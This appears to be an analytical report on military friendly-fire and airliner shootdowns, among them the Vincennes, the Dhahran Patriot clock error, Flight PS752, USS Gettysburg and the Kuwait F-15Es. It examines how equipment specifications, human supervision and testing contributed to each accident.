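| Speed | 350 knots at 29 miles, 371 at 16 miles, 385 at launch | Increasing; 445 knots |
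| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760; no Mode II reply | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Course | Nearly steady, inside the airway and about three miles west of its centreline | Veering towards the Montgomery, into an attack position |
| Identity | No identification of aircraft type | F-14 |

The crew were right that the aircraft was speeding up, though only slightly in the last minute. They were also right that it was off the centreline, but the airway was 20 miles wide. Rogers gave weight to its being off the centreline because the airliners he had seen in the Gulf flew almost exactly down the middle.

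### How the airliner became an F-14

The crew had good reason to expect F-14s. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. On 2 July another American ship had warned one away. Intelligence reports predicted an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the crew had been told that Iranian F-14s used code 1100 in Mode II, a military IFF mode. As the airliner took off, several people in the combat information centre thought they heard someone in the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14. The operator there denied it, but Fogarty thought the first alert probably had come from that room.

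The identification supervisor then read a Mode II reply with code 1100 on his IFF display. Fogarty explained that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The IFF equipment accepted replies only from a small window of range, called a gate, which an operator placed over a target. The supervisor placed the gate over the airliner near the runway and left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas. If a military aircraft there answered the challenge, the supervisor would have seen its code while the airliner was still selected.

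A signal from the ground would not normally have carried that far, but that morning a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and bending them along the surface. The main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, noted in his endorsement that the supervisor's display had shown the code only once.

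Fogarty also suggested that an Iranian C-130 transport might have added to the confusion, because it was sending code 11 in Mode I, another military mode. But the C-130 took off at about the time the missiles launched, so it could have affected only what people remembered afterwards.

The crew had several chances to correct the mistake. The supervisor had checked the airline timetable when the track first appeared, but the flight was late. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the captain's circuit, challenged the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only the Mode III reply. Any aircraft can use Mode III, so the reply did not prove that this was an airliner, but it should have cast doubt on the Mode II reading. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. By then another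 operator had attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens.

### How a climb became a descent

The false altitude reports are harder to explain. According to the Department of Defense, the information on the captain's circuit was correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, at roughly 10:23:45. The information coordinator then began reporting that the airliner was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire.

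The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so an operator had to read it from the small display at his console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to remember one number and compare it with the next. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out shrinking ranges that others took for altitudes. Either mistake would make an approaching aircraft seem to be descending.

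He also consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously changes contrary information to fit. The coordinator was certain he was watching an attack, and he used every gap on the circuit to remind the captain's team about it. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test because it could account for almost any misreading, and the medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed.

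Rogers had also reorganised his team in a way that made errors harder to catch. He had moved his most experienced air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and relied on that officer's advice. An officer with only on-the-job training took over as anti-air coordinator. In the final two minutes the new coordinator's console repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon, but he kept pressing other buttons and found the right one only after Rogers had turned the key. Fogarty thought the information coordinator saw the new anti-air coordinator as weak and took over part of his role. Rogers's adviser was busy sending radio reports to headquarters. He had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the false one, and told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who reported it.

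Some of the altitudes the crew remembered were probably from after the missile hit. Fogarty traced one person's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell towards the sea. Three other people remembered the same figure from before or around the launch. They may have seen it as the aircraft fell and later thought they had seen it earlier. This cannot explain the whole episode, however, because Rogers and his adviser both remembered being told, before Rogers decided to fire, that the aircraft was descending.

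#### The missing track number

Rogers later gave a different explanation, which depends on a change in the airliner's track number. Dotterway reconstructed this explanation from the inquiry's data and her interviews with him.

American and allied ships shared tracks over a radio data link, and each track needed a common number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. Three minutes later a British ship sent the Vincennes a track numbered 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. According to Rogers, this was an American A-6, descending and accelerating.

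Rogers says that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" In his account, an operator typed in the old number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and the console displayed the A-6's data. The recordings show that someone at a fire-control console called up 4474 for five seconds at about that time. The console displayed an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

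Dotterway found an almost linear relationship between range and altitude in the Aegis data, with a correlation of -0.997. Adding this one reading weakened the correlation to -0.293. The change shows that the reading came from another aircraft, as its range and bearing already did, but not that anyone reported the A-6's data to Rogers.

The crew's recollections provide better support. Two people remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, far above the airliner's but close to the A-6's, and another remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet when the airliner was at 8,400. But the information coordinator recalled noticing the change of number while the airliner was more than 30 miles away. The computer also dropped the A-6's track 40 seconds after the operator called it up, before the false altitude reports reached the captain's circuit. The idea that the aircraft was descending might have come from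 the A-6's data, but the coordinator could not have been reading that data when he repeated the claim in the last half-minute.

Fogarty concluded that no track-number "crossover" had occurred, on the grounds that no other aircraft had carried the number 4131. But Rogers's theory concerns the reuse of 4474, which appears in the inquiry's own timeline, so Fogarty's finding does not refute it.

### The findings and their endorsements

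Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and said that it "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system for tactical information. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told. He held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle.

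Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the system had worked. In his view, identifying the type of aircraft was a job for human judgement, and nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it. He went further than Fogarty in blaming Iran, which he thought bore the principal responsibility.

Crist and Crowe disagreed in their endorsements about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He also thought that removing the F-14 label would have made little difference, because the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy. Crowe's argument defends the crew, but it also makes the standing order more important. If the ship would probably have fired without either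 error, the rules and the warnings the crew had received need more explanation than the misread numbers do.

Crist directed his command to correct the instruction that treated all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. Fogarty had recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

Most of Fogarty's other recommendations were practical:

- The Navy should consider adding altitude to the large screens, and find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track.
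- It should study how stress affects crews on ships like the Vincennes, and whether a psychological profile could help choose people for such work. The Navy later began a research programme on decisions under stress.
- It should train crews to tell airliners from attackers in crowded skies. Some target drones in live missile exercises could fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to simulated enemies.
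- The Vincennes should strengthen the anti-air coordinator's position, and the captain's air-warfare adviser should not also have to act as a radio operator.

Crist wanted battle simulations to include measures of how people performed under stress and overload. Crowe asked for a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room with Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, and came away thinking the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended further "human engineering" of the displays.

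Carlucci approved the report, as modified by the endorsements, on 19 August 1988. He also ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had given to one officer, whose name is blacked out in the instruction the Department of Defense published. Crowe had argued that the officer's performance was not culpable, and that a letter meant as private advice could not serve its purpose amid so much publicity.

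### Objections to the official account

Dotterway thought Fogarty had overemphasized stress. Her main complaint was that the ship lacked feedback to help the crew notice and correct an error, including any warning that a track number had changed. Her explanation blames the design more, and it doesn't depend on whether Rogers was right about the A-6. An operator who forgets to move an IFF gate has made a mistake, but the designers had given him a gate that could drift away from the selected aircraft.

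The official reply is that the correct altitude was always available and would have taken seconds to check. Crist criticized the air-warfare adviser on these grounds, since he only had to glance at his console. That is a fair criticism of one officer, but it does not explain why the crew had to check a spoken report against a small number on a separate display while the ship was fighting gunboats. Fogarty acknowledged part of this problem when he wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

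The warnings are also disputed. Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the emergency frequency and answer "significantly negligent". American ships broadcast nine warnings, but five went out on a military frequency that airliners were not expected to answer. The other four went out on the civil emergency frequency. Three of these came from the Vincennes and addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and position. Only the last, from the Sides, gave a transponder code, and it came less than a minute before the Vincennes fired its missiles.

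A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, concluded that the pilots either were not listening on the emergency frequency or did not realise that the warnings were for them. Fogarty's findings are closer to ICAO's than to Crowe's. He thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres to listen, and he called the Navy's standard warnings ambiguous. The ships could not easily call the pilot on an air traffic control frequency, because each had only one suitable radio and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

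Later critics questioned the Navy's honesty as well as its explanation. In July 1992 Newsweek accused the Navy of a cover-up, partly over the ship's position in Iranian waters. Crowe denied the charge before the House Armed Services Committee that month. The fuller text of the Department of Defense report, since declassified, states that the Vincennes entered Iran's territorial waters during the gun battle. Two of its warnings to the airliner had described the ship as operating in international waters.

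The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they still posed an imminent threat, and Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. The ship's position still weakens Crowe's attempt to put most of the responsibility on Iran, because Rogers's decision to close on the boats partly caused the gun battle that left him so little time. The position does not affect what the radar recorded about the airliner.

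### Did the system misbehave?

The Navy's analysts found the recorded Aegis data accurate, and witnesses on the Sides confirmed that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civil transponder code. On the official evidence, then, Aegis neither misidentified the airliner nor showed it descending. A routine check after the accident found that one of the 16 phase shifters in the Vincennes's IFF antenna had no output, which could have let in occasional replies from the wrong direction. Fogarty did not consider this fault significant, and his explanation of the Mode II reading does not depend on it.

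The main failure was in supervision. The crew accepted a single stray reading, then misread or misreported the computer's correct altitude data, and the officer best placed to check the altitude did not do so. The crew trusted one another's reports over the machine's data, so this was not automation bias.

The finding that the equipment "functioned as designed" rules out only a malfunction. An IFF gate that stays fixed, track numbers that change without an alert and large screens that don't show altitude can all meet their specifications and still be wrong for a crowded strait. The order to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy could be wrong in the same way. These were specification failures in the equipment and the rules around it, and they made it easier for the crew to make mistakes and harder to notice them.

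Events on the frigate Sides suggest that a crew could still identify the airliner with the information available. Two of the frigate's operators recalled judging from the transponder code and altitude that the aircraft was an ordinary Iranian airline flight. They said they told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain decided the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier than Rogers's because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards him.

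## Comparison cases from 1991, 2020 and 2024

Several kinds of failure overlapped in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. These failures are easier to tell apart in three other accidents. At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery missed a missile because its designers had assumed it would never run for long. Over Tehran in 2020, an Iranian crew shot down an airliner after aligning their radar in the wrong compass direction. In the Red Sea in 2024, an American cruiser fired at two Navy jets while its crew believed that their faulty identification equipment was working.

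### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Six Patriot batteries were defending the area's airfields and ports, but the one assigned to Dhahran Air Base did not fire.

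Congress asked its watchdog, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out whether software caused the failure. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces it to a rounding error in how the battery's computer handled time. GAO's staff checked the Army's explanation against the program, down to individual machine instructions, so the technical cause is better established here than in any of the other accidents.

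#### From rounding to a third of a second

Patriot tracks a ballistic missile by predicting where it will be. When the radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the detection to calculate a small region of sky, called the range gate, where it should appear next. The system then processes only what the radar picks up inside the gate. An object there confirms that the target is a Scud, but if the gate is in the wrong place, the system finds nothing and does not engage.

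The computer's clock counted tenths of a second after the system started and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the registers that held numbers during a calculation were only 24 bits long.

GAO doesn't print the arithmetic, but a simple reconstruction reproduces its figures. Suppose one of the 24 bits holds the sign and the other 23 hold the fraction. The computer can then store only whole multiples of 1/8,388,608 (2 to the power of 23). One tenth is 838,860.8 of these units, and the computer drops the 0.8. Every tenth of a second is therefore too short by

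0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 comes to about 0.343 seconds. GAO gives 0.3433.

The first three columns below are GAO's figures. The last assumes that the gate kept drifting at the rate Israeli crews had measured, 20 per cent of its width in eight hours.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate's width |
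|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A 50 per cent shift moves the target from the centre of the gate to its edge. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud beyond that point. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The distances in the table are the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, and they imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or roughly 1,680 metres per second. At that speed the gate would have been about 575 metres off instead of 687, and the battery would still have missed the Scud.

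A prediction depends on the interval between two moments, so equal errors in the two times would have nearly cancelled. Some part of the calculation must have used a more accurate time than the rest, but GAO doesn't say which.

#### The assumption about running time

Patriot's designers expected it to fight in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. To avoid detection, a battery would operate for only a few hours in one place and then move. Under those conditions the rounding error would hardly matter. After four hours the clock would be about 0.014 seconds slow, which would shift the gate by nine metres for an aircraft at top speed.

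In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the Army put Patriot batteries in permanent positions, left them running and used them against targets two and a half times as fast as those in the original plan. The drift grows with both running time and target speed, so the new mission increased it in both ways. A test that followed the original plan could not have exposed the problem, however realistic it was in other ways.

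A 12-hour test might also have missed the drift if testers recorded only hits and misses, because the system could still track a Scud until it had run for about 20 hours. The Israelis found the drift because they ran data recorders on their Patriots and measured where the gate was. American commanders didn't use their recorders because they feared that doing so would shut the system down.

The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials there thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for eight hours at a time, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not work out when the drift would make a battery useless. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, which reaches 50 per cent after 20 hours.

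On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset its clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

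#### What kind of failure it was

The Patriot computer at Dhahran was running its program exactly as written, although Army investigators first said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that a computer failure had "paralyzed" the system. The rounding can fairly be called a bug, since GAO noted that programmers can get more precision out of 24-bit registers with specially written software, but it was harmless in the use the designers had planned for. The accident is therefore best described as a specification failure, in which the Army used the weapon outside the assumptions behind its design and nobody went back to check them.

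Supervision also failed, but in Huntsville, where officials knew about the drift and had a remedy that took a minute and a half. The warning they sent out did not say how long the system could safely run. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the soldiers at the consoles had any sign of the drift.

### Flight PS752, January 2020

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran for Kyiv on the morning of 8 January 2020, five days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran's air defences were on high alert. Minutes after take-off, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. The missiles came from a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles.

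According to WGBH (2020), nobody took responsibility for several days, until Iran admitted that it had mistaken the aircraft for an American missile. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report later. Canada, which had lost citizens in the crash, set up its own forensic team. The team's account, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, accepts the basic sequence of events but disputes much of Iran's explanation.

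#### The misaligned radar

A mobile radar measures direction relative to the vehicle that carries it. Converting this to a compass direction requires the vehicle's heading, so the crew must align the radar after a move. The Iranian investigators said the crew had not followed the alignment procedure correctly, which left an error of 107 degrees. DW reported that they wrote that this "initiated a hazard chain" leading to further mistakes.

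An error of this kind rotates the whole radar picture around the launcher. The airliner was flying roughly north-west, on a heading of 309 degrees. Adding the 107-degree error and subtracting a full circle gives 56 degrees, roughly north-east, which is the heading the battery saw, according to World of Aviation. An aircraft climbing away from Tehran's international airport therefore appeared to be flying towards the capital from the south-west. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that the Iranian report gives 56 degrees on its map but 52 in its text. The Canadian team put the misalignment at 105 degrees but agreed about its effect, and added that the target would have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq, where American forces were based.

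The rotation would not have changed the target's measured distance, height or speed. It evidently did not affect the missiles' aim either, presumably because the launcher tracked the target and guided the missiles with the same wrong reference. A misaligned Tor could therefore pass a firing trial against a drone on an empty range. The crew could discover the error only by comparing the radar picture with an outside reference, such as a known landmark or the airport's departure routes.

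Iran and the Canadian team disagreed about how long the crew had to notice the misalignment. Iran said that the unit lost its alignment during a 100-metre move at 04:54 and was then on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. On that account, the crew had only a few minutes to notice. The Canadian team thought the unit had probably been operational for six hours, and that the operator had either failed to align it or failed to notice and correct the error in that time. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the team's analysis, called Iran's claim about the move "unsubstantiated and questionable". The team's missile experts conceded that standby could have hidden the error if it meant switching off the radars, but Iran gave no details. It is also odd for an air-defence unit to stand idle for more than an hour during a high alert.

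The Canadians also asked why the operator's superiors had not noticed the misalignment. They thought a military organisation should have detected one this large and ordered the unit to stand down until someone had corrected it. Iran has not explained why that didn't happen.

#### The missing reply

The Iranian military knew about flight PS752. It had raised its alert level at about 04:00 and told air traffic controllers that airliners would need military clearance to leave. AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reports that the Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared the flight to depart. World of Aviation puts the clearance at 06:10.

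That information did not reach the launcher's operator. According to Iran's final report, he had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and get approval to fire. Communication lapsed, and he fired the first missile without receiving a reply. The Canadian team could not establish where this centre was, how it fitted into the Guards' command structure, or whether the launcher belonged to a larger battery. It is therefore unclear whether the centre he failed to reach was the one that had cleared the flight.

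Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the Tor operator apparently had no authority to fire on his own judgement. If Iran's description of the rules is accurate, he was required to hold his fire unless he heard from the centre, and the airliner would have been spared if he had done so.

PS752 therefore comes closest of the three cases to a pure supervision failure. Nobody has reported a broken part. The crew gave the system a false direction, nobody corrected it, and the operator fired without approval. The designers might share the blame if the Tor could go on alert without checking its alignment, but neither country's findings settle that. Nearly everything known about the operator's conduct comes from Iran, whose government had an interest in confining the blame to a single crew. The Canadians' questions about command are the best reason to consider failures above the crew.

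### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, with a later version of Aegis. In December 2024 it was in the Red Sea, commanding air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose group was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December, early on the 22nd local time, it fired two Standard missiles at F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

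The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* retells the event from the airmen's statements. The crew of the first jet, a tanker, watched the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The second jet, which had just refuelled from the tanker, was about a minute behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) puts the gap at about 100 feet. Marine Corps Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

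The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out, but the public version still contains far more information about the equipment than anything released on the Patriot shootdowns.

#### Faulty equipment that the crew trusted

The ship had two main ways of recognising a friendly jet, and both had been unreliable for weeks. One was Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Investigators found its performance "noticeably degraded", with repeated outages. That evening it was down for about three hours.

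The other was IFF, which crew members said had several intermittent faults. The display sometimes showed old replies, or failed to show replies in Mode 5, the successor to the Mode 4 used in 2003. At other times the system did not match replies to tracks from the network that pools the ships' radar data. Information about the faults had not been properly passed up the chain of command. The people on watch that night did not know that the IFF was failing to identify the jets.

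The missing replies misled the crew much as they had in the Tornado shootdown, but this time the fault was in the ship's own equipment, where the crew could have discovered it. A crew that gets no replies from aircraft it knows to be friendly has strong reason to suspect its own receiver. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also concluded that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. This reliance is closer to automation bias than anything the crew of the Vincennes did with Aegis.

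Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

#### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown. A member of the strike group's staff told investigators that the group's exercise had lasted two days and left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

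The ship also had no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. His team later came to believe all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets still in the air were labelled "unknown".

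The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. The strike group's lawyer noticed signs at 23:25, the minute the firing began, that one of the supposed cruise missiles was friendly, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes, by which time the ship had fired its second missile.

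#### The judgement on the captain

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Washington Times (2025) reports that multiple pieces of data had indicated the aircraft were friendly.

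The 2025 investigators judged Hodges by "the totality of information available", including information that his team had failed to notice or pass on. This is a stricter standard than Fogarty applied to the captain of the Vincennes, whom he judged by what the crew had reported. The investigators justified it partly by saying that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills. That argument is reasonable for faults that had lasted for weeks, but it is harder to apply to the planning and the long separation from the carrier, which others had decided.

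Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and training. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times and The War Zone say the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the investigation doesn't state whether he left for cause. The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" but declined to publish them.

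#### A problem on other ships

At the briefing on the investigation, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". He described it as a problem of interoperability, or how systems work together, and said the Navy and its contractors had worked to correct the software. A second officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum covers more than IFF, because the more than 30 ships that had fought in the region had found several other faults in the Aegis software. The work was still going on in December 2025.

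The official summary leaves all of this out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. The Aviationist likewise reported that no mechanical failure had contributed. But the investigators named the deficient IFF and Link 16 among their reasons for faulting the decision to fire, so that may be true only in the narrow sense that nothing mechanical broke. The Navy's summary blames only people and omits the equipment problems, which is the opposite of the simplification in Central Command's statement on the Tornado.

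The Gettysburg shootdown involved both a technical failure and a supervision failure, and either one alone probably would not have caused it. Working IFF would have identified the jets. A crew that knew its IFF was unreliable would have had reason to wait, or to ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. The technical failure is harder to classify. Link 16's outages were malfunctions. The IFF software also malfunctioned if its specification required it to work with the other systems aboard. But if each component met its own specification and nobody had properly specified how they should work together, it was a specification failure.

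### A caution from Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of a war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), published the same day, says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

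Early coverage took "air defences" to mean missile batteries on the ground, as most readers would, so the losses looked like a repetition of 2003, in the same country and with three jets instead of one. That account changed within two days. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the first findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have been responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* had similar information from unnamed sources. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed out that the first official statements had not specified whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. He added that a single fighter might have fired three missiles while Iranian drones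 were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

By May, Air Force Times (2026) was reporting the Kuwaiti fighter's role as fact. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in a version covering events up to September, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire over Kuwait, does not identify who shot them down, and notes that attributions may change. On 24 September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that experts who had studied images of the incident thought a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit at least one of the F-15Es. He added that the investigation was still open and that the reasons for the misidentification had not been fully explained.

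Who fired affects how the accident should be counted. If a ground battery fired, its classification software and engagement mode would be obvious possible causes. If a pilot fired, the case probably has more to do with how fighter crews identify targets, and it does not belong among the failures of automated air defence. The evidence now points to the fighter, but no final finding had appeared by late September 2026.

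## What tests and exercises had shown before and after the accidents

The published inquiries contain very little about how the Army had tested Patriot before it went to Iraq. The RAF board's summary covers classification criteria, training and procedures, but not trials. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its summary mentions earlier evidence only once, noting that Mode 4 had also performed poorly in training exercises. An appendix lists about 40 briefings to the board, including presentations by Raytheon, the National Security Agency, the Army's Patriot office and a joint team that evaluated combat identification. It lists none from DOT&E or the Army's test command.

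The testers' own plans and annual reports are better evidence, although they often leave out results. Testing can fail to prevent an accident in three ways. The testers may never try the condition that causes it. They may see the failure, but nobody fixes it. Or they may test each part separately and miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together or when the sky is as crowded as in war. More than one of these can apply to the same accident. At Dhahran, Patriot's designers had not planned for the system to run for long periods, and after Israeli crews discovered the drift, the correction arrived the day after the attack.

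### What the Army planned to measure in 1996

*Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) is one of the few detailed documents from before the war. It describes how the Army planned to test an earlier Patriot upgrade, with new software and communications equipment, before the PAC-3 missile was ready. It gives the Army's criteria for success but not the results of the trial.

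The upgrade is relevant to the Tornado because it included software for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Patriot would use an object's flight profile and other classification data to identify these missiles and the aircraft that might carry them. The criteria in use in 2003 may have been different, but they were of the kind the RAF board later criticised.

The Army scheduled the trial for May and June 1996 at Fort Bliss, Texas, and White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico. Ordinary soldiers would operate part of a battalion. In field exercises, crews would search for and track real aircraft without firing. Crews would also take turns on a flight mission simulator, which feeds artificial targets into real Patriot equipment. Finally, they would fire two missiles at two targets.

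The testers planned to measure the share of aircraft and other targets, excluding ballistic missiles, that Patriot correctly identified as friendly, hostile or unknown. They also planned to record how many anti-radiation missiles it classified correctly and how many simulated attacks by such missiles a battery survived.

The Army's requirements also limited erroneous engagements to a percentage that remains classified. This was the most direct measure of accidents like those of 2003, but the 1996 trial left it out. Ash and colleagues postponed it to the first operational test of the complete PAC-3 system, which would have a further classification upgrade. Waiting for the final software made some sense, but the Army planned to release the 1996 upgrade to units that November. They would therefore receive software for recognising anti-radiation missiles before an operational test had checked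 it against the limit.

This matters because some of the other measures give higher scores to a system that labels more objects as threats. If Patriot labelled every fast, descending object an anti-radiation missile, it would score perfectly on recognising those missiles. Its score for classifying aircraft should fall, but only if the test includes aircraft that, like the Tornado, descend towards the battery without answering IFF.

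Another weakness was that the Army would judge the upgrade's mission performance mainly by whether it improved on the previous version of Patriot. That is a sensible way to check whether new software has made things worse, but a fault in both versions would not count against the new one.

The plan also called for recording interference from other Army, Navy, Air Force and allied transmitters. The testers would compare how well the old and new versions exchanged voice and data despite it. To catch a false track like the one Hawley describes on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, they would also have had to check whether interference could make a nonexistent object appear on the radar screen.

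Ash and colleagues planned to evaluate Patriot's built-in data recorder in a developmental test in September 1994 rather than in the 1996 field trial. This smaller omission affected the later inquiries. Riggs reported that in 2003 none of the electronic data recorders worked in the battalion that shot down Lieutenant White.

### The operational tests of 2002

The Army ran no dedicated operational test in fiscal year 1998, according to DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, though developers continued to work on classification and identification. The main trial of PAC-3 came in the first half of 2002, after 11 successful development tests. Nine of those were against aircraft, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, and an official told FlightGlobal that they were "scenario realistic and threat representative".

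The operational flight tests went less well, particularly when the crew had to fire several missiles at once. Defense Daily's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* describes one test in which a missile hit its target but a second failed to launch. The Pentagon postponed its decision on full-rate production, and the official told FlightGlobal that the programme would demonstrate all the fixes in the summer and autumn of 2003. DOT&E completed its formal report on the system in October 2002, five months before Patriot units were using PAC-3 in Iraq.

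Defense Daily reported that defence officials were satisfied that the Army had solved the technical problems before deploying the PAC-3 missile. They may have been right, but DOT&E noted that PAC-3 had finished operational testing without demonstrating ripple fire, the launch of several missiles in quick succession.

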